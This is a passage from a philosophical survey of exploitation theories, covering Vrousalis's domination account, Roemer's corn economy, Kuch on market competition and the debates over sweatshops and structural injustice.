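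In the 2019 article, Vrousalis seems to require much more. He writes that exploiters "must treat weakness as an opportunity for self-advancement". He says that the person who exploits B in the pit knows how the offer degrades B and "culpably uses her power to bring it about". He also says that employers use their power deliberately, because "you don't make a profit by fluke". The coat buyer doesn't fit this description, because he doesn't know about the seller's hunger and so isn't treating it as an opportunity.

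But Vrousalis doesn't make knowledge or culpability part of the definition. On the 2019 account, domination requires A to have power over B and a disposition to use it in a way that makes B act because of it. People can have dispositions they have never noticed, such as a disposition to interrupt women more than men.

A kindly employer can therefore be an exploiter. Vrousalis describes a capitalist who gives all her profits to charity, and says her intentions are "irrelevant". She is still disposed to get as much labour out of her workers as she can, because she would otherwise lose ground to competitors. An employer who presses for more work whenever it is profitable, and has never wondered why his workers put up with it, can also be an exploiter without knowing it.

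Suppose an employer doesn't press his workers at all, offers them meaningful work on good terms, and receives no more labour than he gives. Vrousalis thinks he still dominates them, because they can do this work only with his permission, but doesn't exploit them, because he receives no dividend.

This disposition resembles responsiveness. The second garage, which raised its price on the moor for as long as that paid, takes whatever its customers' weakness allows. Vrousalis would also ask why the drivers pay. They pay because the garage has what they need and will otherwise withhold it. His theory therefore depends more on why one person gives in than on what the other is thinking. This may be why he can describe the exploiter's mind in such different ways without changing most of his verdicts.

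### Adam, Eve and Regulator

All these cases need only two parties. In *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), Vrousalis asks what must be added to make domination structural. He answers in a blog post about the article with a story about Adam and Eve, who live alone on an island. Eve accidentally falls into a pit. Adam could get her out without losing anything, but he demands that she do the housework for ever while he relaxes. If she accepts, he exploits her and therefore dominates her, but this domination is merely interpersonal. We can suppose that Adam would have treated a man the same way, and that a man could just as easily have fallen in.

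Vrousalis then adds a third party called Regulator, who pushes only women into pits. Regulator pushes Eve in, and Adam makes the same offer as before. His motives need not have changed. But Eve is in the pit because she is a woman, and any other woman could be pushed in too. Vrousalis says Regulator has turned Adam's domination of Eve into a kind of sexist domination.

He explains the need for a third party by comparing the case with a promise. If one person promises another a copy of *Crime and Punishment*, the promise gives the second person a power over the first, who now owes her the book. Two people are enough to create this power, but a bystander who rewards people for keeping promises and penalises them for breaking them makes it part of a stable practice. In the same way, Regulator keeps men in a position to make offers like Adam's. Adam could do this himself by digging pits for women,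 but he would then be acting as a regulator as well as a rescuer.

A regulator can be a person, a social role or an internalised norm. In a comment on the blog post, Anca Gheaus asked what Vrousalis would say if Adam and Eve were alone but both believed that women should do the housework. Under the article's definition, that belief could be the regulator.

Something can help domination continue without being a regulator. Vrousalis imagines that he trips over a wire and accidentally causes the death of the leader of a feminist revolution, so that patriarchy survives. He isn't a regulator, because his clumsiness has nothing to do with patriarchy. He considers two stricter tests. On the first, the regulator's contribution must express and uphold the relationship. On the second, the regulator must be morally responsible for it. He doesn't choose between them, but the first fits the rest of his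 account better, because a norm can't be morally responsible for anything.

In 2019 Vrousalis had distinguished structural from interpersonal domination by whether a structure needs the domination to survive. A prison needs guards who enforce discipline, so their domination of the prisoners is structural. If one guard is more violent than the prison requires, the excess is only interpersonal. In his later account, the test is whether some third party upholds the guard's power.

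Regulator makes the exploitation possible, but Adam is the one who exploits Eve. Vrousalis thinks that people who say structures themselves dominate confuse the conditions that make domination possible with the party that dominates. On his view, a social structure can't exploit anyone, though a person can exploit someone because of it. He also distinguishes wrong from blame, holding that a dominator's power is unjust but that this doesn't make him blameworthy for having it.

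### Employer, worker and the law of property

In a capitalist economy, the employer takes Adam's place and the worker takes Eve's. The main regulator of their relationship is the state, which enforces property law, but market norms also help. Vrousalis's example is a cook with no property who gets a job in a privately owned cookshop. The owner sells what she cooks, pays her half the money as wages and keeps the rest as profit.

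The state upholds this arrangement by enforcing the owner's control of the kitchen, the cook's control of her own ability to work, and the contract between them. Unlike a slave, she is free to refuse the job, but the police will remove her if she comes in to cook her own dinner.

The cook can also leave for another cookshop, so it may seem that no particular owner dominates her. Vrousalis answered this objection in 2013 with a story about three thugs. Each is too weak to rob a man alone, but together they can. One demands the man's money, gets it because the other two are standing there, and runs off without sharing it. He has used a power he has only as a member of the group. An employer likewise relies on the other kitchens having owners too. In a 2019 version of the pit case, one rescuer offers B work for life at $2 a day and another offers $1. B takes the $2, and Vrousalis thinks the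 more generous rescuer exploits her.

The thugs work together when they threaten the man, whereas most employers have no common plan. Vrousalis therefore imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, some of them former prisoners who squeezed through gaps in their cells. Few can get through, so guards remain about 1 per cent of the population, although nobody planned that proportion. Each guard keeps order for his own benefit and may even expect the others to neglect their duties. Together the guards have power over the prisoners, but they share no intention to use it together.

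Vrousalis doesn't object to all bosses or all markets. He considers a system devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which firms still pursue profit but the government redistributes the money equally afterwards. If a boss in this system tells a cook to use mushrooms instead of tomatoes, the cook learns that mushrooms are less wasteful. Under capitalism, she also learns from the same instruction what she must do to get a raise or avoid being fired. This contrast may be too sharp, because a capitalist's cook can care about waste and a cook in Carens's system may still worry about what happens if she ignores her boss.

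### Arneson's objections

Arneson argues that people can exploit others without having power over them. In his example, farmers take turns guarding their neighbourhood at night, or pay towards the cost. A few refuse to contribute because they know the others will protect them anyway. Arneson says these free riders take unfair advantage of their neighbours and exploit them, but have no power over them.

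Vrousalis agrees that this is unfair but denies that it is exploitation. He compares the free riders to a refugee who hides in a boat and crosses a river while somebody else rows. He would call it exploitation if the farmers who kept watch all lived at the edge of the village, where bandits do most harm. The others could then endanger them by refusing to help, and so would have power over them. This is consistent, but many people would say that the original free riders exploit their neighbours too. Vrousalis is willing to give up the word if necessary and suggests calling his own concept "shmexploitation", but he argues that it picks out a distinctive wrong whatever we call it.

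In another of Arneson's examples, a husband makes his unemployed wife watch horror films and action films. Then she gets a good job, he loses his income, and she insists on romantic comedies. Arneson thinks she uses her power to bring about a just result and wrongs nobody. Vrousalis compares the couple to two people who take turns being each other's slave, one on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays. The outcome is equal, but each still dominates the other.

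The comparison is rather strong for a disagreement about films. Vrousalis says that it matters how the wife gets her way, and that threats of violence would taint even a fair rotation. That seems right, but Arneson's example includes no such threats. If ordinary bargaining power makes someone a master, most couples often dominate each other, and the charge loses much of its force.

In a reply to Arneson, Vrousalis (2016) similarly argues that defining exploitation as unfairness trivialises it, because the word "exploitation" then adds nothing. The economist Roberto Veneziani, who later wrote *Exploitation as domination?* (2024) with Ferguson, suggested to Vrousalis that domination could be a kind of exploitation, rather than the reverse, if exploitation is taking unfair advantage and disrespect is one kind of unfairness. Vrousalis avoids this conclusion by denying that exploitation has to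 be unfair, so his answer depends on whether his examples of fair exploitation are convincing.

### Whether owners always dominate

Vrousalis has also argued that capitalists dominate workers just by owning the means of production, however they are disposed to use them. A benevolent slaveholder still has power over his slaves, and Vrousalis thinks a benevolent capitalist is in a similar position. In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, Cordelli (2025) rejects this view.

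She argues first that owning a factory doesn't guarantee power over anyone. The owner can hire people only if investors and lenders expect the factory to make money. When the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in the early 1980s, many factories closed and 2 million manufacturing jobs disappeared, although the machines worked as well as before. A slaveholder's power over his slaves doesn't depend on investors' expectations in this way.

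This is a good reply to the claim that owners always dominate, but it doesn't help the owner of a busy cookshop, who has customers, credit and a queue of people who need work. Vrousalis's account requires only that the people who actually hire workers have power over them.

Cordelli's second argument is about the job offer itself. Many republican philosophers define domination as exposure to another person's arbitrary power to interfere, where interfering means removing, replacing or misrepresenting someone's options. An employer who offers a bad job to a destitute person adds an option and removes none. Cordelli concludes that the employer may exploit the worker but doesn't dominate them, a combination Vrousalis thinks is impossible.

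Vrousalis had rejected that definition in 2013, partly because he thinks domination can leave people with more options. The rescuer at the pit gives B a choice she didn't have before, but dominates her by what he asks in return. The argument is more damaging to *The Capitalist Cage*, where Vrousalis says his account works with the republican view of domination as well as his own. If Cordelli is right about job offers, the account works only with his own view of domination.

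Cordelli thinks the distinctive wrong of capitalism is a form of alienation. Private investors decide what a society will build, so its citizens can't regard their common future as something they have made together. She doesn't deny that capitalists often exploit workers, but she doubts that we can always find an owner who intends to support the domination of labour. Working-class pensioners, for example, often have no reasonable alternative to investing their savings, and can't foresee what their investments will lead to.

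Suppose a pension fund owns the cookshop. A pensioner receives a little of what the cook produces but has no control over her and has never heard of the place. The manager controls the cook's work but passes the profit on. Neither clearly both dominates the cook and is enriched by her labour. Vrousalis could say that they exploit her together, since his 2013 definition allows the exploiter to be a group or a coalition, but most members of this coalition would not know they belonged to it.

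## Exploitation through ownership and market competition

The pensioners whose fund owns the cookshop have no intentions toward the cook, and the manager may be following a budget that somebody else set. Marx took a similar view of capitalists in general. In the preface to *Capital* (1867), he says he treats individuals only as the bearers of class relations and interests, and is less inclined than other writers to hold them responsible for the relations that made them what they are. On Marx's view, the length of the working day doesn't depend on whether an employer is kind or cruel, because any employer who wants to stay in business has to keep up with his competitors.

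Marx gives the example of twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, that petitioned in 1863 for a law to restrict children's working hours. They deplored the conditions but said that competition made it impossible to end them by agreement among themselves. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year. The manufacturers knew what they were doing to the children, so they would count as exploiters even on Ferguson's definition. But Marx's point is that competition explained the long hours, rather than the manufacturers' knowledge or motives.

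### Unpaid hours

Marx's account of what the capitalist gains relies on the labour theory of value, according to which the value of a commodity is the amount of labour needed to produce it. A worker's ability to work is also a commodity, and its value is the labour needed to produce her food, clothing and other necessities. Suppose she works 12 hours a day and her necessities for the day take 6 hours to produce. In effect, she works 6 hours for herself and 6 hours unpaid for her employer. Marx calls the ratio of unpaid to paid hours, here 100 per cent, the rate of exploitation.

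Economists have largely abandoned the labour theory of value since the 1870s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as problems for the theory that land has a price although nobody made it, and that there is no satisfactory way to convert an hour of skilled work into hours of unskilled work. The theory also seems to imply, wrongly, that industries with many workers and few machines earn the highest rate of profit.

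Another problem is that labour isn't special in the way Marx thought. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, accepts the theorem that profits are positive if and only if workers put in more labour than it takes to produce what they get. But the same is true of oil. In a profitable economy, it takes less than a barrel of oil to produce a barrel of oil, even counting the oil used to make the drilling equipment, so oil is "exploited" too. The exploitation of labour therefore can't be the explanation of profit. Someone who cares about exploited workers but not about exploited oil must have a moral reason.

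Many Marxists say that their concept of exploitation is purely scientific and deny that it implies injustice. Verso Books' *The labour theory of value and the concept of exploitation* reproduces an essay in which G. A. Cohen finds it hard to see why anyone would use the word unless it named an injustice. Cohen thought the charge of exploitation could be made without the labour theory of value. He argued that even if workers don't create value, they create the products that have value, and capitalists take part of the value of those products.

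### A thousand people and 500 units of seed

Roemer starts from property instead. He imagines an economy of 1,000 people, each of whom needs one unit of corn a week and would like to do as little work as possible to get it. They can grow corn in two ways:

- On the farm, 3 days of labour produce 1 unit of corn, without any seed.
- In the factory, 1 day of labour and 1 unit of seed produce 2 units of corn, one of which replaces the seed.

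There are 500 units of seed, and corn takes a week to grow, so nobody can use the same seed twice in a week.

Suppose first that everyone owns half a unit of seed. Half a day in the factory turns it into one unit of corn, and a day and a half on the farm produces another half unit. Everyone therefore works 2 days, and can eat one unit and keep half a unit for the following week.

Now suppose that five people own 100 units of seed each and the other 995 own none. The owners can't use all their seed by themselves, so they offer jobs at one unit of corn for 2 days' work. This is better than farming, but 500 units of seed provide only 500 days of work, which is enough for 250 people. The other 745 want these jobs too and are willing to work longer for the same pay. If people don't mind the factory any more than the farm, the working week rises to 3 days, and a hired worker ends up no better off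 than a farmer. (Roemer mostly uses a figure of 2.5 days, because he supposes that people prefer farm life and need some inducement to give it up.)

With a 3-day week, the factory employs about 167 people and the other 828 stay on the farm. Each owner harvests 200 units, keeps 100 as seed, pays about 33 in wages and has about 67 left, without doing any work.

Nobody has set out to exploit anybody. Roemer (1982), in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class*, says of an earlier version of this economy, with different figures, that the outcome "is not the consequence of any coercion or cheating". The owners want corn, but they needn't know why people accept such long hours. An owner could arrive at the 3-day week by asking for a little more work each time until applicants stopped coming, much as the garage near the moor arrived at its price.

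The owners can also profit without employing anyone, by lending out their seed. A borrower takes 3 units, works them for 3 days and harvests 6. She returns the 3 units with 2 units of interest and has 1 left to eat. She would have earned the same as a hired worker, but now she has no boss. An owner who lends 100 units still makes about 67. Roemer concludes that exploitation doesn't require domination at work. Vrousalis could reply that the lender dominates her anyway, since she can't get seed without his permission. Roemer recognises this as a second kind of domination, but thinks we really object to it because the seed is so unequally divided.

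### Withdrawing with an equal share

Roemer's 1982 book proposes a general test of exploitation, based on what would happen if a group withdrew from society. A group is exploited in the capitalist sense if three things are true:

- Its members would be better off if they withdrew with an equal share, per person, of all the property that can change hands, such as land, machines and seed.
- Everyone else would then be worse off.
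- Everyone else dominates the group.

If the 995 people without seed withdrew on these terms, they would take half a unit each and work 2 days instead of 3. The five former owners would also have half a unit each and would have to work 2 days instead of none. The first two conditions are therefore met.

If the 995 may instead take only what they already own, which is nothing, they gain nothing by leaving, because they would still work 3 days on the farm. Roemer uses this version of the test for feudalism, where a serf with his own plot would have been better off without a lord. A defender of free markets could say that this is also the right comparison for the corn economy, and that the workers therefore have no complaint. The two sides can agree about everyone's wages and disagree only about which alternative to compare them with.

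The test doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. Unlike Steiner's theory, it doesn't require a past theft either, because it uses equal ownership as the comparison. But under the first two conditions alone, too many people would count as exploited. If two islands had no contact and one had much better land, the people on the poorer island would gain from an equal share of all the land and the others would lose, yet neither group would be exploiting the other.

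The third condition rules this out, but Roemer didn't define domination. *The theory of exploitation as the unequal exchange of labour*, by the economists Veneziani and Yoshihara (2018), reports that he later replaced it with the requirement that the exploiters gain by virtue of the labour of the exploited. This also excludes the islands case, but it implies that people who are too ill to work exploit the workers whose taxes support them, which hardly anyone would say. The workers would be better off if they left with an equal share of property, the sick would be worse off, and the sick gain from the workers' labour.

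Thrift also causes trouble. In another Roemer story about Karl and Adam, each man starts with half a unit of seed. Karl works 2 days a week, which is just enough to live on. Adam works 5 days in the first week, eats one unit and has one and a half units of seed left. He then lends this to Karl every week for one unit of interest and never works again. Karl still works only 2 days, since he can now use the factory instead of the farm. Karl gives more labour than he receives, although the two men began as equals and both like the arrangement.

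The withdrawal test gives a similar result in the second week. There are now 2 units of seed, so Karl's equal share would be 1 unit and he could live on 1 day's work, while Adam would have to start working again. The test gives the same result whether Adam saved his wealth or inherited it.

The full version of Roemer's essay, *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, proposes that exploitation is any distribution that results from an "unjust inequality" in productive property. If Adam is entitled to his savings and the sick are entitled to support, neither Adam nor the sick are exploiters. The disadvantage, which Roemer accepts, is that the concept of exploitation no longer helps us decide whether an economy is unjust, because we have to decide that first.

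### Exploited by nobody in particular

The 828 farmers in the corn economy have no employer and eat all the food they grow. Roemer still counts them as exploited, along with the hired workers, because they work longer than the labour time embodied in their corn. Under his technical definition, a person can be an exploiter or be exploited, but "A exploits B" has no meaning, so it is hard to say who exploits the farmers.

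There are many ways to compare the labour people give with the labour they receive, including at least six in Roemer's 1982 book. Veneziani and Yoshihara try to identify what they have in common. In their simplest example, growing one unit of corn takes *a* units of seed and *L* units of labour. The total labour *v* in a unit of corn includes the labour in the seed, so

*v* = *va* + *L*, and therefore *v* = *L* / (1 − *a*).

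Someone who receives *c* units of corn is exploited if she works more than *vc*, and is an exploiter if she works less.

But it isn't always obvious how much labour a thing contains. In Roemer's factory, each unit of corn takes half a unit of seed and half a day, so *v* is 1 day. The economist Michio Morishima counts the least labour that could have produced a person's goods, which is also 1 day for a unit of corn. When everybody owns an equal share of the seed, they all work 2 days for one unit, so by his definition they are all exploited and there are no exploiters. Roemer avoids this by counting 2 days of labour in a unit of corn, since there isn't enough seed to grow all of it in the factory.

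Under Veneziani and Yoshihara's general condition, the labour a person receives can be a range. Suppose a worker works 40 hours, and the goods she could buy with her wages took between 25 and 35 hours to make, depending on what she chooses. She is exploited, because she gives more labour than the most she could receive. If the range were 35 to 45 hours, she would be neither exploited nor an exploiter. Veneziani and Yoshihara don't claim that differences between labour given and received are unjust, and they note that other theorists define exploitation as a relation between people.

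It seems wrong to say that the farmers are exploited, though they are badly off. Their availability benefits the owners, who would otherwise have to compete for the remaining workers, which would shorten the working week. But the owners gain nothing from what the farmers produce, so the farmers are more like the unemployed. Roemer asked whether such people are exploited in a footnote to his 1982 book, but didn't pursue the question there. A non-relational definition is a reasonable way to measure inequality in an economy where thousands of strangers contribute to every shirt. It is less suitable for accusing anyone, since a worker can't use it to identify who has taken advantage of her.

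### How competition encourages exploitation

Roemer attributes exploitation to unequal ownership, so he would expect an equal division of property to end most of it. But in *The market, competition, and structural exploitation*, Hannes Kuch argues that firms would still exploit customers, suppliers and bystanders even if everyone had a fair share of productive property, because the market allows, encourages and pressures them to do so.

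Kuch describes three main opportunities. A firm can use its market power, as hotels do when they double their prices after a hurricane. It can profit from what customers don't know or don't think about, as when a manufacturer sells cheap printers that need expensive ink. Or it can burden people outside the deal, for example by leaving toxic waste near them.

The printer example also shows how the pressure works. Suppose a printer costs 100 to make, a cartridge costs 10, and most people use five cartridges. An honest firm charges 105 for the printer and 11 for each cartridge, or 160 altogether. Its rival charges 60 for the printer and 30 for each cartridge, or 210 altogether. If buyers compare only the prices of printers, they will choose the rival, which makes 60 on each customer while the honest firm would have made 10. The honest firm must do the same or lose its business. Kuch points out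 that many other kinds of misconduct, such as a doctor taking bribes, don't put others under pressure to do the same.

Kuch calls exploitation structural if it meets three conditions:

- People exploit others significantly and often.
- The pattern is a result of the institution's rules and mechanisms.
- The people involved can be assumed to have had moral scruples when they entered the institution.

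He includes the last condition because it would be too easy to show that markets lead selfish people to exploit each other. He wants to explain why decent people do it, and he argues that competition lowers their standards in small steps. A trader learns to welcome his rivals' misfortunes and to put them out of business without regret. Misleading advertisements then seem only slightly worse, and using loopholes in the law only slightly worse than that. Eventually the trader sees a competitor selling meat very cheaply, suspects that some of it is rotten, and starts mixing rotten meat into his own.

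On this account, the exploiters are people, and they often have at least a vague idea of what they are doing. Competition helps to create the guilty mind that Ferguson requires, rather than replacing it. Kuch even describes "latent exploitation", in which a firm treats its customers fairly only because it fears for its reputation, and keeps looking for a chance to cheat them. This is a bad attitude, but calling it exploitation is odd when the customers have lost nothing.

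Many economists, and philosophers such as Matt Zwolinski, think competition is more of a cure for exploitation than a cause. If one firm makes large profits from ink, others will enter the market and undercut it. Kuch replies that new firms often can't afford to enter, that new products keep creating opportunities for exploitation, and that competition can lead everyone to cut costs dangerously, such as by lowering safety standards.

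Competition may also remove the profit without removing the unfairness. Suppose rival firms give printers away but still sell cartridges for 30. Someone who uses one cartridge pays 30 for goods that cost 110 to make, and someone who uses nine pays 270 for goods that cost 190. The firm breaks even on the pair because the second customer's extra 80 covers the first's shortfall. If the second customer didn't realise this when she chose the printer, she has much the same complaint as before, although the gain now goes to another customer.

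Kuch calls his argument stylised and relies mostly on examples, so we can't infer from it how common such exploitation is. His mechanism seems most likely to work where buyers can't easily see what they are getting, since the honest firm would win if customers could compare the full cost of printing.

### Whether pressure is an excuse

Some owners aren't under much pressure. In the corn economy, an owner who paid one unit for 2 days' work could employ 50 people and still have 50 units left every week. Wages stay low because the workers have to compete with each other. An owner who asks for 3 days' work for the same unit therefore can't say that he had no choice.

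The pottery manufacturers had a better excuse, since a firm that sent the children home early might have lost customers to its competitors. Kuch doesn't think that this excuses exploiters. He suggests that a supplier who must either exploit people or go out of business may have a duty to accept losing his assets, income and status, and to live on social security if necessary. This is a lot to ask, but we would expect the same of someone whose business could survive only by fraud.

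The answer is less clear when closing the business would hurt the workers too. Suppose a clothing brand pays a factory $5 for each shirt. The factory spends $3 on materials and $2 on wages, when a fair wage would be $3. If the owner paid the fair wage, he would lose $1 on every shirt and soon have to close. He imposes the unfair terms, but the brand or its customers receive the unfair gain, apart from whatever he gains by keeping the factory open. The pressure on him is therefore a reason to look for another exploiter, as well as a reason to blame him less.

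Pressure also differs from ignorance, because someone who knows he is under pressure can try to reduce it. The pottery firms couldn't shorten the working day on their own, but they could ask for a law that applied to all of them. A firm that blames competition for its low wages while lobbying against a higher minimum wage has a much weaker excuse.

### Anonymous exploitation

Roemer's owners and Kuch's traders are still individuals. Gabriel Wollner (2019), in *Anonymous exploitation*, argues that exploitation doesn't have to be of one person by another, and distinguishes three other forms:

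- Non-individual exploitation: the exploiter, the exploited or both are group agents, such as companies, which can form and act on aims of their own.
- Non-agential exploitation: one or both are groups that can't act as a single agent.
- Structural exploitation: the structure itself is exploitative.

If the five seed owners formed a company, it could exploit the workers in the first way. If they never spoke to each other, they might still exploit the workers in the second way. This is different from each owner exploiting the people he hires, because no single owner keeps the working week at 3 days. If one owner gave away all her seed, the other four would still have far more applicants than jobs, and the people they hired would work as long as before. The group as a whole explains the workers' poor terms, even though it has never decided anything.

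The third form is harder to accept, because exploiters are supposed to benefit. The rule that lets five people own all the seed makes them rich, but the rule itself gains nothing. It doesn't benefit even in Ehring's looser, subjective sense, because it has no desires to satisfy. Vrousalis would say that the rule upholds the owners' power over the workers and that the owners are the exploiters.

One could reply that a structure benefits by surviving. The workers eat everything they earn and the owners keep all the seed, so every week begins with the same division of property. But a set of property rules doesn't seem to be better off for surviving, just as a river isn't better off for deepening its own bed. Some institutions can clearly benefit, such as a state that taxes the owners' profits, but a state is a group agent, so this would be an example of Wollner's first form.

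A more promising reply is to drop the benefit condition for structures and call a structure exploitative if its rules regularly allow some people to gain unfairly from others. Similarly, we can call a law cruel without thinking that it enjoys anyone's suffering. On this view, a structure isn't exploitative in the same sense as an employer is, and someone other than the structure must still receive the gain.

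According to *Exploitation and the social economy* (Ferguson and Vrousalis, 2019), Wollner thinks his broader notion helps assign responsibility and find remedies, and captures what people are resisting when they protest against exploitation. He has a point about remedies and protests. Persuading one seed owner to be generous would shorten the working week for 50 people, whereas sharing out the seed would shorten it for all 995. It is less clear how blaming the structure helps assign responsibility, since a rule about seed can't compensate anyone for the extra day's work.

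## Is structural exploitation real exploitation or background injustice?

The rule that lets five people own all the seed may be unjust, and a sceptic could say that nothing else is wrong with the arrangement. On this view, talk of structural exploitation confuses transactional exploitation with background injustice, injustice that precedes a deal and affects what each side can demand in it. Philosophers who argue about this mostly discuss sweatshops and drug trials in poor countries, where nobody doubts that the background is unjust.

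An article in the magazine Noema describes a hard case for critics of sweatshops, in which a job is better than anything else open to the worker and she accepts it knowing what it involves. Suppose a woman earns $3 a day sorting scrap, and a garment factory offers her $5 to sew shirts for twelve hours in the heat. She knows from friends at the factory what the work is like, and she takes the job.

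### The sceptics' case

Alan Wertheimer judged whether a deal benefits someone by comparing it with no deal. By that measure, the woman gains $2 a day. He acknowledged that the comparison assumes the factory has a right not to deal with her, and this kind of assumption is sometimes questionable. For example, someone who has a duty to rescue a drowning swimmer harms the swimmer by walking away. But few people think that a clothing company has a duty to open a factory in this woman's town.

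Wertheimer didn't think every mutually beneficial deal is fair. Still, the comparison makes it hard to explain how the company could be doing anything very bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this puzzle through the nonworseness claim, which holds that dealing with someone can't be worse than not dealing with her if you have a right not to, both of you consent and gain, and nobody else suffers. A company that never leaves Ohio does nothing for the woman, and hardly anyone blames it. The company that employs her makes her $2 a day better off, so it's hard to see how it could be worse. Most theorists of exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim. One could also accept it and conclude that the company in Ohio is worse than we thought.

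This argument doesn't depend on why the woman has so few options. Zwolinski (2011), in *Structural Exploitation*, agrees that structural injustice matters, but argues that it doesn't typically determine whether a sweatshop exploits its workers. He also argues that it doesn't typically give the sweatshop, or the multinational companies that buy from it, any special responsibility.

Two of his examples support this. In one, a woman is stranded in the desert through her own bad planning, and a rescuer demands everything she owns. He exploits her, although nobody had done her an injustice beforehand. In the other, an arsonist burns down a house, and a builder charges the owner the normal price to rebuild it. The builder profits from an injustice but does not exploit the owner.

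Zwolinski's example of the builder does less to defend sweatshops than it seems to. The builder charges what he would charge anyone, so the arson brought him a customer without affecting the price. If the woman in the garment factory is poor because of an injustice, that injustice probably affects her wage too. The example shows that profiting from an injustice isn't enough for exploitation, but Steiner could accept that, since his theory requires the injustice to change the terms of the deal.

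Joseph Millum, who has written about international medical research, argues that duties to reform institutions are separate from duties within a deal. As Wenner and Gray explain his argument, a drug company may have a duty to help reform unjust institutions, either as part of a general duty to do good or as a kind of restitution for taking part in an unjust system. Either way, the company would have this duty even if it never met the system's victims.

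Suppose two drug companies profit equally from unfair trade rules, but one runs its trials in Malawi and the other runs them only in Switzerland. On Millum's argument, they have the same duty of reform, so this duty doesn't determine what the first company owes its volunteers in Malawi. The company could fulfill the duty by offering them better terms, but also in other ways.

The encyclopedia's distinction between the source of a vulnerability and the party that profits from it supports the same view. Trade rules might keep the woman poor, but the factory owner gets the cheap labour. He exploits her if he pays her unfairly little. If he pays her fairly, a sceptic will say that the unjust rules are no reason to call the job exploitative.

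Sceptics also have a practical reason for keeping these questions apart. Wertheimer warned of "diversion effects", in which demands for better treatment lead the stronger party to take its business elsewhere. If ethicists insist that volunteers must continue to receive a drug after the trial ends, the sponsor may decide not to run the trial in a poor country. Zwolinski opposed stricter labour standards for sweatshops on similar grounds. Even Jeremy Snyder, who thinks sweatshops can exploit their workers, has adjusted his theory to allow for this, holding that employers in poor countries avoid exploitation if they pay as close to a living wage as they can while still having an incentive to hire. This may protect jobs, but it also means a company owes its workers less if it is more willing to leave.

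### Companies that set the stage

Wenner and Gray think the sceptics overlook what companies do before the deal. Philosophers often rely on small examples, such as a tow-truck driver who comes across a stranded motorist. The tow-truck driver probably didn't cause the breakdown, so it is reasonable to take the breakdown as given. But a multinational company can influence how many options its future workers have.

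Wenner and Gray call this stage setting. A company sets the stage when it uses or commits injustice to rig the background conditions of its deals and so keep or strengthen its bargaining position. In their simplest example, a man steals something a woman needs and then offers to sell some of it back to her at the normal market price. Both would gain from the sale, compared with no sale, but that comparison leaves out the most important fact, which is that he owes her redress for the theft. A company can set the stage less directly by helping to block laws that would have got workers better terms, even if it didn't cause their poverty.

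One of their cases is the labour contract law that China adopted in 2007. The American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai and the US-China Business Council warned that the proposed reforms would be "prohibitively expensive" and would damage foreign investment. According to Wenner and Gray, these warnings led to revisions that left workers with less protection.

Suppose something similar happened where the garment worker lives, and that she would have earned $7 a day under the original proposal. Her job pays $5 a day, which is $2 more than she would earn sorting scrap but $2 less than she would have earned under the proposal. If her employer helped weaken the law, it can't defend the wage just by pointing out that $5 is more than $3, because it is partly responsible for nobody offering her $7.

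Their example from medical research is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Many poorer countries used to limit patents on medicines, and some didn't allow them at all. TRIPS, which the pharmaceutical industry strongly supported, requires every member to recognise strong patents. This weakened makers of cheap generic drugs and made many essential medicines more expensive. Access to healthcare is, along with altruism, one of the main reasons people in these countries volunteer for trials. Wenner and Gray conclude that the industry's lobbying has helped sponsors recruit volunteers while offering them less.

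Suppose a patient needs a drug that costs $40 a month under patent and would cost $5 as a generic. She can afford $5 but not $40, so she joins a trial that offers her treatment and nothing else. If she could buy the generic, the sponsor would have to offer her more than treatment.

Suppose a drug company and a public institute run identical trials in the same hospital, and the company lobbied for strong patents while the institute opposed them. Compared with no trial, both trials benefit their volunteers equally. But Wenner and Gray's argument gives us reason to think the company owes its volunteers more. This seems right, provided that the patients would otherwise have had the cheap generic. A defender of patents would say that nobody would have developed the drug without them. Like Steiner, Wenner and Gray need to know what would have happened without the injustice, although a world without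 one agreement is at least easier to describe than a completely just world.

Companies can also affect the background without asking for anything. Governments know that investors may leave if taxes rise or labour laws become stricter, and some create export zones where they don't enforce the usual protections. Wenner and Gray count this pressure as a passive way of shaping the background. But it less clearly fits their definition of stage setting, because "rigging" suggests a purpose. A company that moves its orders to the cheapest country every year may give governments a reason to weaken their laws, even if the company never thinks about those laws. If this is stage setting, a company can do it unintentionally, but so can almost anyone who looks for a low price.

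Zwolinski takes from Wertheimer a comparison that also concerns the effects of demand. A pimp forces a woman into prostitution, and a customer hires her. The pimp wouldn't coerce her if he didn't expect customers, so the customer is partly responsible for her situation. But the coercion has already taken place, and she may want the customer to hire her because the pimp will otherwise treat her even worse. A clothing company that buys from a country where the government suppresses unions might be in a similar position. The company didn't create these conditions, but its orders help make the suppression worthwhile.

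### What stage setting proves

A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians anticipates part of Wenner and Gray's argument. If you are drowning in quicksand and someone sells you a rope for $50, this may be an ordinary, if distasteful, exchange from which you both gain, but it certainly isn't if he pushed you in. The post accepts that the same would be true of sweatshops if the companies had been directly involved in the injustices their workers had suffered, but says that left-libertarian critics of sweatshops had offered no evidence of this.

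Wenner and Gray provide some evidence of involvement, but not quite of pushing. A company that lobbies against a labour law is more like a rope seller who persuades the council not to put up a ladder. That still seems bad enough to undermine his defence that the customer is better off with the rope. Their evidence mostly concerns trade associations and whole industries, which is a harder problem because a business group may have hundreds of members, some of whom may not know what it said about a particular law.

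Lobbying isn't always unjust, either. The business groups in China might have been right that the reforms would drive away investors. If so, the original proposal could have left some workers with no job instead of a better one. Zwolinski also mentions that a deal between a multinational and a host government could benefit workers on the whole. In such a case, he thinks, respecting workers' rights would seem to conflict with caring about their welfare. So before we can say that a company has set the stage for exploitation, we need to know whether it opposed something that workers were entitled to or that would have helped them.

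A sceptic might also accept stage setting but say that it only adds facts to our description of the deal. Once we know that the company weakened the law, we can take this into account and still judge the contract separately. Wenner and Gray reply that the process is continuous. Low wages leave companies with more money to spend on lobbying, and successful lobbying keeps wages low. Meanwhile, the workers never become secure enough to demand more.

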